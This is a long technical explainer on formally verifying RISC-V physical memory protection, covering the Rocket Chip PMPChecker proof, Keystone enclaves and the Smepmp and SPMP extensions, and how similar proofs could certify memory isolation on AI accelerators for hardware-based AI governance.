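# Formal Verification of RISC-V Physical Memory Protection as a Model for Certifying Isolation on AI Accelerators

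## Memory isolation, formal proof and limits on AI chips

Memory isolation means that each program on a computer can reach only the memory allotted to it. Without it, a faulty or hostile program could read another program's passwords or overwrite the operating system. Processors enforce isolation partly with small circuits that permit or refuse each memory access. RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor carries out, defines one such check, called physical memory protection (PMP). PMP uses a few registers (storage cells inside the processor) and a set of rules to determine which addresses software may read, write or execute. In *Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection*, Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Berkeley, proved that one open-source circuit obeys those rules.

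AI models mostly run on a different kind of chip, an accelerator such as a GPU or TPU, which does arithmetic on many processing units in parallel. Accelerators also have memory to divide up, and some proposals for governing AI would have the chip enforce limits on the work it runs. A government or a rival company would want good evidence that those limits hold, and a proof like the Berkeley one is about the best evidence anyone knows how to produce for a circuit. Such a proof is harder to produce for an accelerator, partly because the two kinds of chip handle memory differently.

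### Addresses, privilege and firmware

Every byte in a computer's main memory has a number, its physical address. Ordinary programs mostly use virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical ones by consulting page tables that the operating system keeps in memory. Consulting these tables is slow, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). A TLB entry can also preserve an old permission, so if software tightens the access rules while the entry remains, the processor may allow an access that the new rules forbid. Cheang and colleagues note that most systems therefore empty the TLB whenever they change physical memory protection (PMP) settings.

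Processors also run software at different privilege levels. Applications have the least privilege and the operating system has more. On cloud servers, a hypervisor, the program that runs several customers' operating systems on one machine, has more still. The most privileged level in RISC-V is machine mode, and only code in machine mode can change the PMP registers. That code is usually firmware, low-level software that comes with the hardware and starts before the operating system. The circuit compares each address with whatever values the registers contain, so even a perfect circuit will enforce the wrong rule if the firmware has put the wrong values there.

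With direct memory access (DMA), a device such as a network card reads or writes main memory without going through a processor core, so a check inside the core does not cover these transfers. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) proves a security add-on for small microcontrollers correct, allowing for an attacker who controls every DMA controller on the device. Its proof needs the extra assumption that a separate signal always carries the address a DMA transfer is accessing.

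### An accelerator and its host

An accelerator usually sits on its own board in a server, and a host computer sends it work over PCIe, the standard high-speed link between a processor and its add-on cards. Wu, Tian and Kim (2023), in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, describe the usual arrangement for a GPU. A driver in the host's operating system sets up one buffer for GPU commands and another for code and data. A copy engine on the GPU transfers the code and data by direct memory access (DMA). The driver also gives each application a "context" with its own page tables, so that one application's work cannot reach another's memory on the card. Because the driver sets up these contexts, an attacker who controls it can map a victim's GPU memory into the attacker's own context and read it.

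*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip with 1,472 small cores and a total of roughly 900 MB of on-chip memory. The chip still has PCIe links, page tables that translate the cores' requests to host memory, and configuration registers that the host can write. A separate microcontroller on the board starts the chip and manages its power. The researchers added a root of trust, a unit that holds a secret unique to the device. The root of trust's firmware sets up isolated sessions and issues attestations, which are signed reports of the chip's identity and the firmware it runs.

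A requester is any hardware unit that can issue a memory access. A simple processor may have only one that matters, but an isolation claim about an accelerator has to hold for all of its cores, its copy engines and the port through which the host accesses it.

### Why anyone wants limits in the chip

Hardware attracts policy interest because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are not easy to copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a few companies dominate the supply chain, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider rival states that will not accept limits on AI without assurance about each other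 and have no inspector they would both trust. The paper proposes a guarantee processor, an auditable processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator, which could verify claims about the accelerator's work or enforce agreed rules, such as a cap on training compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), however, rates hardware security problems as especially severe for on-chip verification, because the same chip runs the work and checks it, and because tightening the check may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product. It suggests separate verification hardware as a way around these problems. With either approach, a suspicious party needs some reason to believe that the mechanism works.

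### What a formal proof consists of

Formal verification is meant to supply that reason mathematically. It has four parts: a specification, a model of the implementation, a machine-checked proof that the two match, and the assumptions that remain unproven. To see these parts in a toy example, suppose a circuit must keep untrusted programs out of a protected memory range from address *lo* to address *hi*, inclusive.

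The specification is a formula that requires the circuit to refuse every request from an untrusted program for an address *a* where *lo* ≤ *a* ≤ *hi*.

The model is a formula that describes what the circuit does. Suppose the designer mistakenly typed "less than" instead of "less than or equal", so the circuit refuses untrusted requests only when *lo* ≤ *a* < *hi*.

A proof would establish that the model satisfies the specification for every possible value of *a*, *lo* and *hi*. No such proof exists here, because the circuit lets an untrusted program access the last address in the range.

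The proof depends on assumptions that the formulas leave out. The model must match the real circuit, and every access must pass through the check, a property known as complete mediation. Someone must have loaded the right values for *lo* and *hi*, and the proof software must be free of relevant bugs. A claim's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold.

Engineers often check circuits of this kind with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. To prove a rule, an engineer has the solver search for values for which the circuit behaves as modelled but the rule fails. Any such values are a counterexample, in this case *a* = *hi*. If the solver establishes that none exist, the rule holds for all values. Sometimes the solver runs out of time before reaching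 either result.

Testing checks only particular values. There are about 281 trillion possible 48-bit addresses, so a billion random tests would have roughly one chance in 280,000 of hitting a single bad address. Any competent engineer would also test the end of the range on purpose, but the bugs that survive testing tend to be ones nobody thought to look for.

In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2025) built a tool for turning hardware manuals into formal models. They applied it to the ThunderX-1, a 48-core server chip with a unit that keeps less trusted software out of secure memory. They let the modelled processor make two arbitrary requests and used a solver to search for any sequence that changed secure memory. The solver found one in which the first request rewrites the permission setting of an otherwise unused region and the second writes directly into the secure area.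 This was possible because the less trusted software could write to the registers that were meant to restrain it. The search on the full model took 1.2 seconds on a laptop, and the vendor, Marvell, confirmed the flaw.

When the researchers changed the model so that only secure software could write those registers, the solver found no violation within two steps. To cover any number of steps, they used induction. They looked for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that implies the security property. Here the invariant is that each region is unused, inaccessible to less trusted software, or entirely outside the protected memory.

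A proof shows only that a design meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) covers a growing body of work in which language models draft properties and proof strategies, and formal tools check whether the properties hold. These tools can reject a false property but cannot check whether a true one captures what the designers meant, and a generated property may be vacuous, meaning true for some trivial reason.

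Tests are also useful, mainly for showing that a flaw exists, but a design that passes them may still fail on an untested request. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated 31 requests to the module that receives configuration commands in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. Thirty reached the internal units behind the module without a privilege check, and the other went to an address with no unit attached. This establishes the flaw in the module, though the researchers note that a filter elsewhere on a finished chip might still block such requests.

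### Certification

A certificate is a third party's statement that a named product meets stated requirements under stated assumptions. The third party may rely on a proof, tests or a factory visit. A certificate differs from a proof mainly in that it covers a product customers can buy, rather than a mathematical model. Anyone with the right software can recheck a proof, while somebody has to be accountable for a certificate that turns out to be wrong.

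A formal model can easily differ from the chip it describes. Fiedler and colleagues modelled the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a small microcontroller board, from its manual, and the solver found a way for less trusted software to raise the privilege of the DMA engine. When they tried the attack on a real board, it failed because the chip silently ignored the crucial write. The chip was safer than its manual implied, but an error in a manual could also hide a real weakness, so a certifier has to ask how closely the model matches the physical chip.

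### The method as a template

The Berkeley work suggests a procedure that does not depend on PMP in particular:

1. Write the manual's rules as formulas. This forces decisions that prose lets people avoid, such as what happens when two memory regions overlap.
2. Derive a model from the circuit's source. The source is usually register-transfer level (RTL) code, the description from which engineers produce the chip. A program should do the translation, since a person who rewrites the circuit by hand may correct its bugs without noticing.
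3. Prove that the model satisfies the formulas, with an SMT solver or with a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof written largely by people.
4. List what the proof assumes. For Cheang and colleagues the list includes the TLB, the unit that reads the page tables, and the software that sets the registers.

The last step may matter most for a certificate, because somebody else has to establish each item on the list by other means.

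### What exists for AI accelerators

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a proof for the memory isolation of a commercial AI accelerator, but several pieces of work come close in different ways.

The closest work in hardware is an MIT master's thesis, *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026). Lee built a small research GPU and proved, in the proof assistant Rocq, that the circuit obeys its instruction set. Under the main theorem, if the host loads each program and its data properly, the data it downloads afterwards will satisfy that program's specification. The thesis has no theorem that one customer's program cannot read another's data, but it shows that a parallel processor of this type is not too complicated for a proof down to the circuit.

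Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues (2023), in *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection*, proved a form of isolation on a RISC-V microcontroller with more than five million state variables, a DMA engine and a small arithmetic accelerator. The solver first found a leak. An attacker's program can set the accelerator to fill a stretch of memory and then hand over to the victim. Whenever the victim uses the same memory device, the accelerator is delayed, so the attacker can later check how far it got and infer how often the victim accessed memory. The researchers moved the victim's data to a private memory and restricted the few units that could reach it. The proof then succeeded in three rounds, the longest taking just under three hours. This is good evidence that the method can handle requesters other than the processor core. However, the chip had no caches and ran one task at a time,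 and the proof assumes that the attacker cannot read the victim's memory directly.

The ThunderX-1 also has an accelerator for compressing data, and Fiedler and colleagues proved that software can configure it so that it never modifies unrelated memory. An AI accelerator would need almost exactly this property. But they based their model on the manual, simplified the address-translation unit and limited the engine to a single channel, so the second step of the template is missing. NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, which combines Arm cores with a GPU, was the hardest of their eight platforms to model. Its specification ran to almost 9,700 lines, more than twice the length of any other, and none of their four proofs covers it.

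Formal verification of isolation is much further along on the host side. *Formalization of security* (2026) surveys machine-checked isolation proofs for operating-system kernels and hypervisors, including one for a model with caches and a TLB. In June 2026, Amazon Web Services put a formally verified component that isolates virtual machines into general commercial use. Wu and colleagues went as far towards the GPU as a host-side proof can go by verifying a small hypervisor that controls which software may reach the GPU's buffers and contexts. They assumed that the GPU and its firmware work correctly. None of the five earlier designs in their comparison had any formal verification. Separate research, such as *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026), aims to prove that the programs GPUs run are correct, but this gives little protection against a customer who writes a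 hostile program.

Commercial accelerators isolate their users' work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode in which the links between host and GPU carry only encrypted data, and the GPU releases its session keys only after it passes attestation. Outsiders can test the circuits and firmware behind that mode, but they cannot prove that these always work as they should. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the same technology, lists the proprietary ecosystem and the lack of public specifications among the obstacles to a comprehensive check. Without the full manual and the source code, which NVIDIA has, an outsider cannot complete the first two steps of the template.

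## How RISC-V physical memory protection decides an access

Suppose an operating system executes an instruction that reads eight bytes at physical address 0x80004000. (The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16.) Before the read happens, the PMP circuit compares the address with a numbered list of entries. Entry 0 covers the 64 KiB of memory starting at 0x80000000 and grants no access, while entry 1 covers all of memory and grants full access. The address lies in both regions, but entry 0 alone decides because it has the lower number, so the read fails.

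Each hart has its own list and its own check. "Hart" is RISC-V's word for a hardware thread, which is either a processor core or one of several instruction streams sharing a core.

This example covers most of PMP. It leaves out how the registers encode the list and what happens in awkward cases, such as an access that lies only partly inside a region. Anyone who wants to prove the circuit correct has to settle all of these details, and some are easy to get wrong.

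### The registers

The current rules are in RISC-V International's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13*. A chip can have 0, 16 or 64 entries, although the designer may fix some of them at zero, which makes them unusable. (Cheang and colleagues worked with an earlier limit of 16.) Each entry consists of an address register and one byte of configuration. CHIPS Alliance's *Physical Memory Protection*, the documentation for an open-source core called VeeR EL2, gives the layout of that byte:

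| Bit | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | L | Locks the entry and applies it to machine mode as well |
| 6–5 | – | Unused, always 0 |
| 4–3 | A | Addressing mode: 00 off, 01 top of range, 10 four-byte region, 11 power-of-two region |
| 2 | X | Permits execution |
| 1 | W | Permits writing |
| 0 | R | Permits reading |

*RISC-V Memory Protection* (BK, 2025) uses the example byte 0x1B, or 00011011 in binary. Read from left to right, the bits describe an unlocked entry that uses power-of-two addressing, forbids execution, and permits writing and reading. Changing the leftmost bit to 1 locks the entry and makes the byte 0x9B.

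The check covers every access by user mode (applications) and supervisor mode (the operating system), including instruction fetches. It also covers the page-table reads that the hardware makes while translating a virtual address. These reads count as supervisor accesses, so the operating system cannot use the translation hardware to read protected memory. Machine mode is mostly exempt, though firmware can set a status bit that subjects its own reads and writes to a less privileged mode's permissions. When an access fails the check, the hart jumps to an error handler with a code for the type of access: 1 for an instruction fetch, 5 for a read and 7 for a write.

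### Three ways to describe a region

In top-of-range mode, an entry's address register marks where the region ends, and the previous entry's address register marks where it begins. Entry 0 has no predecessor, so its region begins at address zero. The registers leave out the lowest two bits of every address because the smallest possible region is four bytes. In the example from CHIPS Alliance, entry 0 holds 0x400 and entry 1 holds 0x800, which are the addresses 0x1000 and 0x2000 divided by four. Entry 0 therefore grants no access to addresses 0 to 0xFFF, and entry 1 grants full access to addresses 0x1000 to 0x1FFF.

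This mode can describe a region of almost any size, but it makes neighbouring entries depend on each other. Raising the value in register 0 enlarges the first region and shrinks the second. If the second region's lower bound reaches its upper bound, the second entry matches nothing, and a later entry or the default decides the access instead.

The four-byte mode covers one aligned group of four bytes, and its register holds the group's address. Some chips support only coarser regions and omit this mode.

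The power-of-two mode, which the manual abbreviates to NAPOT (naturally aligned power of two), fits both the start and the size of a region into one register. The size must be a power of two and at least eight bytes, and the start must be a multiple of the size. For a 64 KiB region at 0x80000000, the register should contain 0x20001FFF, for the following reasons:

1. 64 KiB is 65,536 bytes, or 2^16. Because the region starts at a multiple of its size, all its addresses are identical except in their lowest 16 bits.
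2. Leaving out the lowest two bits turns 0x80000000 into 0x20000000. The lowest 14 bits of this number are all 0 and carry no information about where the region starts, so they are free for another use.
3. NAPOT uses them for the size. A register ending in 0 means 8 bytes, 01 means 16 bytes, 011 means 32 bytes, and each further 1 doubles the region. With *k* ones at the end, the size is 2^(*k*+3) bytes. For 2^16 bytes, *k* is 13.
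4. Thirteen ones in binary are 0x1FFF. Adding this to 0x20000000 gives 0x20001FFF.

In binary the result is 0010 0000 0000 0000 0001 1111 1111 1111. The last 0 separates the address bits on its left from the size bits on its right. To test an address, the circuit ignores that 0 and everything to its right and compares the remaining bits. For a 64 KiB region, this means dropping the last four hexadecimal digits of the full address. 0x8000ABCD becomes 0x8000, which matches, while 0x80010000 becomes 0x8001, which does not.

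The encoding is compact, but a small mistake can change the region's size substantially. With one more trailing 1, the register would contain 0x20003FFF and the region would be 128 KiB. If the firmware's author omitted the size bits and wrote 0x20000000, the entry would cover only eight of the intended 65,536 bytes.

Firmware usually has a helper function for this calculation. BK reproduces the one in OpenSBI, a widely used open-source firmware for RISC-V. This function clears the low bits of the start address before adding the ones. A request for 64 KiB at 0x80008000, which is not a multiple of 64 KiB, would therefore also produce 0x20001FFF, and the entry would not cover the upper half of the intended region. Other code may reject such a request first, but the PMP circuit cannot detect the mistake.

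### Which entry decides

For each memory operation, the hart in effect does the following:

1. It finds the lowest-numbered entry that covers any byte of the operation. If there is none, machine mode succeeds and the other modes fail.
2. If that entry does not cover every byte, the operation fails in all modes.
3. If the hart is in machine mode and the entry is unlocked, the operation succeeds.
4. Otherwise, the operation succeeds only if the entry's R, W or X bit permits that type of access.

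The manual illustrates the second step with an entry that covers addresses 0xC to 0xF. An eight-byte access to addresses 0x8 to 0xF fails, even if that entry grants every permission and the next entry covers all eight bytes. The hardware applies this step before it checks the lock bit, so the step can also block machine-mode accesses at an entry that would otherwise not restrict them.

An eight-byte access cannot cross the edge of the 64 KiB region above if its address is a multiple of eight, but a misaligned one can, for example at 0x8000FFFC. Chips may split misaligned accesses into smaller operations and check each one separately. The same instruction can therefore succeed on one chip and fail on another, even though both comply with the manual. A split write can also store its permitted part before the other part fails, so a specification that a refused write leaves memory unchanged would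 be false for these instructions.

People also tend to misstate what happens when an access matches no entry. Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2019), in *Keystone*, write that such an access gets no permissions in any mode, and BK's article likewise describes unmatched accesses as faulty. Under the manual's rules, this is true only in user and supervisor mode. The mistake does no obvious harm to either explanation, but in a formal specification it would cause a correct circuit to fail the proof.

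If a chip has PMP entries but all of them are off, every user and supervisor access fails, so an operating system cannot run until the firmware grants access to some memory. On a chip with no entries, PMP does not block any access.

### The lock bit

Setting an entry's L bit applies the entry's permissions to machine mode and makes the hart ignore any attempt to change the entry until the next reset. The two effects belong together because faulty or malicious machine-mode code could otherwise remove a restriction on itself by rewriting the entry. For a locked top-of-range entry, the hart also freezes the previous address register, which holds the region's lower bound.

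*Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (Huyghebaert, Keuchel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four neighbouring regions. Entry 0 is unlocked and grants no permissions, so only machine mode can use its region. Entry 1 lets the lower modes read and entry 3 lets them read and write, while machine mode keeps full access to both regions. Entry 2 is locked and read-only, so even machine mode cannot write there.

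Locking an entry does not stop a lower-numbered entry from overriding it. If entry 5 is locked but entry 4 is not, machine-mode code can set up entry 4 to cover the same region, and entry 4's permissions will then apply. Locked entries therefore have to come first in the list.

### How Keystone uses the entries

Keystone is an open-source system that runs programs in enclaves, sections of memory that even the host operating system cannot read. A small machine-mode program called the security monitor controls the PMP registers. Each enclave contains an application and its own small operating system, which runs in supervisor mode and manages the enclave's page tables. PMP must therefore isolate the host and enclave operating systems from each other, but both run in supervisor mode, and PMP's permission bits do not distinguish between them. Keystone therefore changes the PMP entries whenever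 a hart switches from one to the other.

According to Keystone's documentation, the monitor sets the first entry at boot to cover its own memory, from 0x80000000 to 0x80200000, with no permissions. This entry has to stay unlocked because locking it would deny the monitor access to its own memory. The monitor then sets the last entry to cover all of memory with full permissions. The operating system can use everything except the monitor's region, where the first entry takes priority.

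To create an enclave, the operating system picks a stretch of memory and loads the program into it. The monitor checks that the stretch overlaps neither its own memory nor another enclave, and assigns it a free entry with no permissions. It also computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents so a remote user can later check which program the enclave contains. If the operating system then tries to read the enclave, the access matches both the enclave's entry and the last entry. The enclave's entry takes priority, so the read is denied.

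When a hart enters the enclave, the monitor turns on the permissions in the enclave's entry and removes the operating system's general access. In the documentation, the last entry shrinks to cover a small buffer through which the enclave and the operating system exchange data. Lee and colleagues instead describe a separate entry for that buffer. When the hart exits the enclave, the monitor reverses the changes. *HPCCFA*, a 2026 paper, still describes Keystone as switching its PMP rules this way.

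The table shows the result for an enclave with a shared buffer. The monitor runs in machine mode and can access all of these regions at all times.

| Memory | Operating system, before the enclave runs | Enclave, while it runs | Operating system on another hart, while the enclave runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | No | No | No |
| This enclave | No | Yes | No |
| Other enclaves | No | No | No |
| Shared buffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
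| Rest of memory | Yes | No | Yes |

The monitor also has to clear old permissions from the TLB. The manual requires machine-mode software to run the SFENCE.VMA instruction after changing PMP registers on harts with virtual memory; on other harts, changes take effect without it. When the operating system destroys an enclave, the monitor erases the enclave's memory before returning it to the operating system and frees its PMP entry.

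The number of entries limits the number of enclaves. The monitor needs two entries, and each enclave needs one more. According to Keystone's *RISC-V Background*, the open-source Rocket Chip has eight entries per core by default, which leaves room for six enclaves, and the virtual machine in the emulator QEMU has 16, which leaves room for 14. Either limit would be too low for a cloud provider with hundreds of customers on one machine.

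Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the PMP specification and its hardware implementation contain no bugs. Keystone's monitor adds only about 1,600 lines of code, few enough to make verification plausible, but all of Keystone's isolation depends on the PMP circuit.

### Smepmp: restricting machine mode

Ordinary PMP lets firmware keep the operating system out of firmware memory, but it cannot give the operating system a region that machine mode cannot access. An attacker who controls the operating system could therefore put code or data in the operating system's memory and trick buggy firmware into using it. The Smepmp extension to PMP, ratified in November 2021 according to RISC-V International's *Ratified ISA Extensions*, lets firmware make regions accessible to the operating system but not to machine mode.

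The details are in RISC-V International's *"Smepmp" Extension for PMP Enhancements for memory access and execution prevention*. The extension adds a machine-mode register with three new control bits. One of them, machine-mode lockdown (MML), changes what the existing permission bits mean. An entry with L set to 1 now normally belongs to machine mode alone, and one with L set to 0 to the lower modes alone. Certain combinations describe shared regions, including the combination of write permission without read permission, which ordinary PMP leaves undefined. Four of the sixteen cases show how much changes:

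| L, R, W, X | Ordinary PMP | With MML on |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | Lower modes read and write; machine mode does anything | Lower modes read and write; machine mode has no access |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | All modes read and execute | Machine mode reads and executes; lower modes have no access |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | All modes do anything | All modes read only |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Reserved | All modes read and write |

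The same register contents can therefore give different results depending on the MML bit, so a specification that left it out would get some accesses wrong. Existing software would also need changes. Keystone's first entry is unlocked and grants no permissions, so turning on MML would block the monitor from its own memory. OpenSBI has a related problem because its firmware sometimes has to read the operating system's memory. In Chauhan's patch, *lib: sbi: Add support for Smepmp*, the firmware reserves entry 0 for temporary access to that memory and enables it only when needed.

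Another new bit reverses machine mode's default, so that an access matching no entry fails in machine mode too. Once this bit or MML is set, it stays set until a reset. The third bit lets firmware edit locked entries, which helps during start-up, when firmware may need to add restrictions on itself and merge them later. If it were left on afterwards, the locks would protect almost nothing, and the specification recommends that vendors who do not need it fix it at 0.

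The Smepmp specification assumes that machine-mode software may have bugs but that no attacker has taken it over. An attacker with full control of machine mode could rewrite page tables or add new entries for the lower modes, and Smepmp does not guarantee protection against such an attacker.

### SPMP: rules that the operating system sets

Since only machine mode can change PMP entries, an operating system normally uses page tables to isolate its applications from one another. Small controllers often have no paging hardware, so their operating systems have had to run in machine mode or call the firmware for every change. *RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* (Du and Yang, 2026) describes the extension that RISC-V International ratified for such systems in August 2026. SPMP gives supervisor mode between 1 and 64 entries of its own, which use the same addressing modes as PMP entries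 and the same rule that the lowest-numbered entry takes priority.

An access from a lower mode must pass both the PMP and SPMP checks, so the operating system can narrow what the firmware grants but never widen it. SPMP entries, unlike PMP entries, distinguish between supervisor and user mode, using an extra bit that marks memory as belonging to applications. The operating system can never execute code in that memory, and it can read or write data there only after setting a status bit. Unlike machine mode under PMP, supervisor mode has no access by default once SPMP entries exist, so the operating system must be granted access to its own memory before it can run.

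PMP and SPMP can share hardware. Firmware chooses a boundary in the list of entries, and all entries from that number upwards become SPMP entries. With 64 entries and a boundary of 16, PMP has 16 and SPMP has 48. Firmware can move the boundary later, but the reassigned entries keep their old contents. A rule that the operating system wrote for an application could therefore become a machine-level rule unless the firmware first sets those registers to suitable values.

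An optional register with one on/off bit per entry speeds up switching between applications. If there are enough entries for every application, a 64-bit processor can turn off one application's regions and turn on another's with a single write. Du and Yang also warn that regions share boundaries in top-of-range mode, so shrinking the operating system's region may accidentally enlarge an application's. They recommend two address registers for each region, which is safer but halves the number of regions available.

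SPMP stops applying as soon as the operating system turns on paging, and page tables take over. It suits microcontrollers better than server processors, although an accelerator board may well contain both.

### Other harts and devices

A PMP entry affects only its own hart, so when Keystone creates an enclave, the monitor must interrupt all the other cores so that each one closes the region in its own list. If the monitor missed a core, the operating system there could still read the enclave through the open last entry, even though the PMP circuit on every core was correct. Destroying an enclave requires the same interrupts, but entering and leaving one does not, because the other cores keep the region closed throughout.

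*RISC-V PMP*, an overview of the standard from around 2021, points out that PMP does not check devices either. An operating system that cannot read an enclave could have a DMA engine copy the enclave's contents into an ordinary buffer, and PMP would not block the copy. Firmware can prevent this attack with a PMP entry that blocks the operating system from the DMA engine's control registers. But the operating system would then have to go through the firmware for every transfer, which would be very slow for a device that transfers data constantly. RISC-V has a separate design for checking devices directly, called IOPMP.

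## How the Rocket Chip memory checker was proved correct

Rocket Chip is an open-source generator of RISC-V processors. Its PMPChecker module computes PMP permissions from the contents of the PMP registers, the hart's privilege mode, and the address and size of one access. It returns three bits that indicate whether the hart may read, write or execute at that address. Cheang and colleagues proved that these bits agree with formulas they had written from the RISC-V manual. They described the work as a first step towards verifying Keystone, the enclave system whose isolation depends on PMP.

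### The manual's rules as three formulas

In the formulas, each active entry *i* describes a region with a lower bound lo(*i*) and an upper bound hi(*i*), and an address *x* is in the region if lo(*i*) ≤ *x* < hi(*i*). The entry's addressing mode determines how the hart computes both bounds from the address registers.

The region function *r* takes an address and returns the lowest-numbered entry whose region contains it, if there is one. The alignment function *a* is meant to be true when an access lies entirely within the region of a given entry. (Programmers usually call an access aligned when its address is a multiple of its size, which is a different condition.)

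Let *x* be the address of an access's first byte, *s* its size in bytes and *t* its type: read, write or execute. In simplified notation, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", the three properties are:

1. Low privilege: in user or supervisor mode, if *r*(*x*) = *i*, then granted(*t*) = *a*(*x*, *s*, *i*) ∧ permits(*i*, *t*).
2. No matching region: if no entry contains *x*, then granted(*t*) is true in machine mode and false in the other modes.
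3. High privilege: in machine mode, if *r*(*x*) = *i*, then granted(*t*) = *a*(*x*, *s*, *i*) ∧ (¬locked(*i*) ∨ permits(*i*, *t*)).

Every access falls under exactly one of the three properties. Under the first, an application or operating system can make an access only if the deciding entry covers all of it and has the right permission bit. The second sets the default when there is no deciding entry, giving machine mode full access and everyone else none. The third lets machine mode ignore the permission bits of an unlocked entry but not those of a locked one, and an access that extends outside the entry's region fails in either case.

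### From Chisel source to solver

PMPChecker is 48 lines of Chisel, a language for writing programs that generate circuits. Those lines can produce many different checkers, depending on parameters such as the number of PMP entries. Chisel's compiler translates the design into FIRRTL, an intermediate language and framework that Izraelevitz introduced in *Unlocking Design Reuse with Hardware Compiler Frameworks*. In FIRRTL, the parameters already have values, so the code describes one particular circuit.

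Engineers building a chip would normally have the compiler turn the FIRRTL into Verilog, a standard hardware language. Cheang and colleagues instead used a tool called LIME to translate it into the modelling language UCLID5. In *UCLID5*, Seshia and Subramanyan present the language and its verifier as a response to systems that increasingly mix hardware, software and other components. This suited Cheang and colleagues, who hoped to go on to verify Keystone's software.

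The UCLID5 model has 1,125 lines, about 23 times as many as the Chisel source. Much of the growth is probably repetition, since a Chisel loop over the PMP entries becomes separate logic for each one. The researchers then encoded the three properties in UCLID5 as conditions for the model to meet. UCLID5 checks such conditions with Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 in effect searched for a combination of register contents, privilege mode, address and size for which the modelled circuit's output would differ from the formulas, and found none.

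Automatic translation avoids copying errors, but it adds the tools to the trusted computing base. A bug in LIME could produce a model that meets the specification when the circuit does not. The proof also depends on the Chisel compiler producing Verilog that matches the FIRRTL, because the proof is based on the FIRRTL and does not cover the later step to Verilog.

The proof covers only Rocket Chip's default configuration, which has eight entries. If a manufacturer chose 16, the same 48 lines of code would produce a different circuit, and the proof would have to be run again. Rerunning it should take little effort, but a certificate would have to state which configuration it covers.

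### Why the proof took 41 seconds

The whole verification took 41.331 seconds, despite the huge number of cases. On a 32-bit RISC-V processor, each entry has 32 address bits and six meaningful configuration bits, so eight entries have 304 bits and about 3 × 10^91 possible settings, not counting the addresses a program might request. Z3 reasons about comparisons such as *x* < hi(*i*) instead of trying each case, and it helps that the circuit and the formulas make many of the same comparisons.

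The problem is easy mainly because PMPChecker is combinational logic, meaning that its outputs depend only on its current inputs. A circuit with memory might fail only after a particular sequence of a thousand requests, and the solver would have to rule out all such sequences. This usually requires an invariant, like the one Fiedler and colleagues had to find for the ThunderX-1.

Cheang and colleagues proved PMPChecker correct by one-step induction. The circuit keeps no state between steps, so a single step with arbitrary inputs covers everything it can do, and they didn't need to find an invariant.

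Most of an accelerator, including its copy engines, queues and caches, keeps state, so the 41-second proof time is a poor guide to how long proofs about those parts would take. It is more useful for estimating the time to verify a permission check that designers have deliberately kept separate and stateless.

### An eight-byte read that the formulas get wrong

Z3 cannot check whether the three formulas match the manual, so a reader has to test them by hand. Accesses that only partly overlap a region are a good place to start.

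Suppose entry 0 covers the four bytes from 0x1004 to 0x1007 and grants no permissions, while entry 1 covers 0x1000 to 0x1FFF and grants all permissions. An application tries to read eight bytes starting at 0x1000, of which the first four are permitted and the last four are forbidden.

Under the manual's rules, entry 0 determines the result because it covers some of the bytes, and the read fails because entry 0 does not cover all of them.

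Under the printed formulas, the first byte alone determines which entry applies. Address 0x1000 is outside entry 0, so *r*(0x1000) = 1. The access lies entirely within entry 1, which permits reading, so the read succeeds. If a circuit were built from these formulas, a program could read a protected four-byte word by starting the read four bytes before it.

The formulas also do not fully define *a*. They constrain it with an implication, where a definition would need "if and only if", so for some accesses they do not determine whether *a* is true or what the correct result is.

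Small changes to the two functions fix both problems. The region function should take the size as well as the address, and return the lowest-numbered entry *i* for which lo(*i*) < *x* + *s* and *x* < hi(*i*). Together, these conditions mean that the access and the region share at least one byte. The alignment function should be true if and only if lo(*i*) ≤ *x* and *x* + *s* ≤ hi(*i*). In the example, the region function now returns entry 0 because 0x1004 < 0x1008 and 0x1000 < 0x1008. The alignment function is false because 0x1004 is greater than 0x1000, so the read correctly fails.

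This gap is probably only in the paper's notation, not in the proof itself. Rocket Chip's source tests whether an entry matches at least one byte of an access, then whether a matching entry contains the whole access, so the circuit follows the manual here and refuses the read. If the researchers had given Z3 the first-byte rule with a fully defined *a*, it should have reported this read as a mismatch, assuming that the configuration accepts eight-byte accesses, but it reported no mismatches.

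Two explanations remain for the gap in the paper's notation. The UCLID5 model may state the any-byte rule correctly, with the notation only summarizing it loosely. Or the model may constrain *a* as loosely as the notation does, so that it allows a refusal without requiring one. The first explanation seems more likely, but the successful proof is consistent with both.

Anyone with the UCLID5 model could test this by deliberately changing the modelled checker so that it grants this one read, then rerunning the proof. If the proof fails in Z3, the model's specification is sound on this point. If it still succeeds, the specification doesn't rule out the read, and the original result is weaker than it looks. Any formal specification is worth testing this way, because a successful proof looks the same whether the specification is strict or lax.

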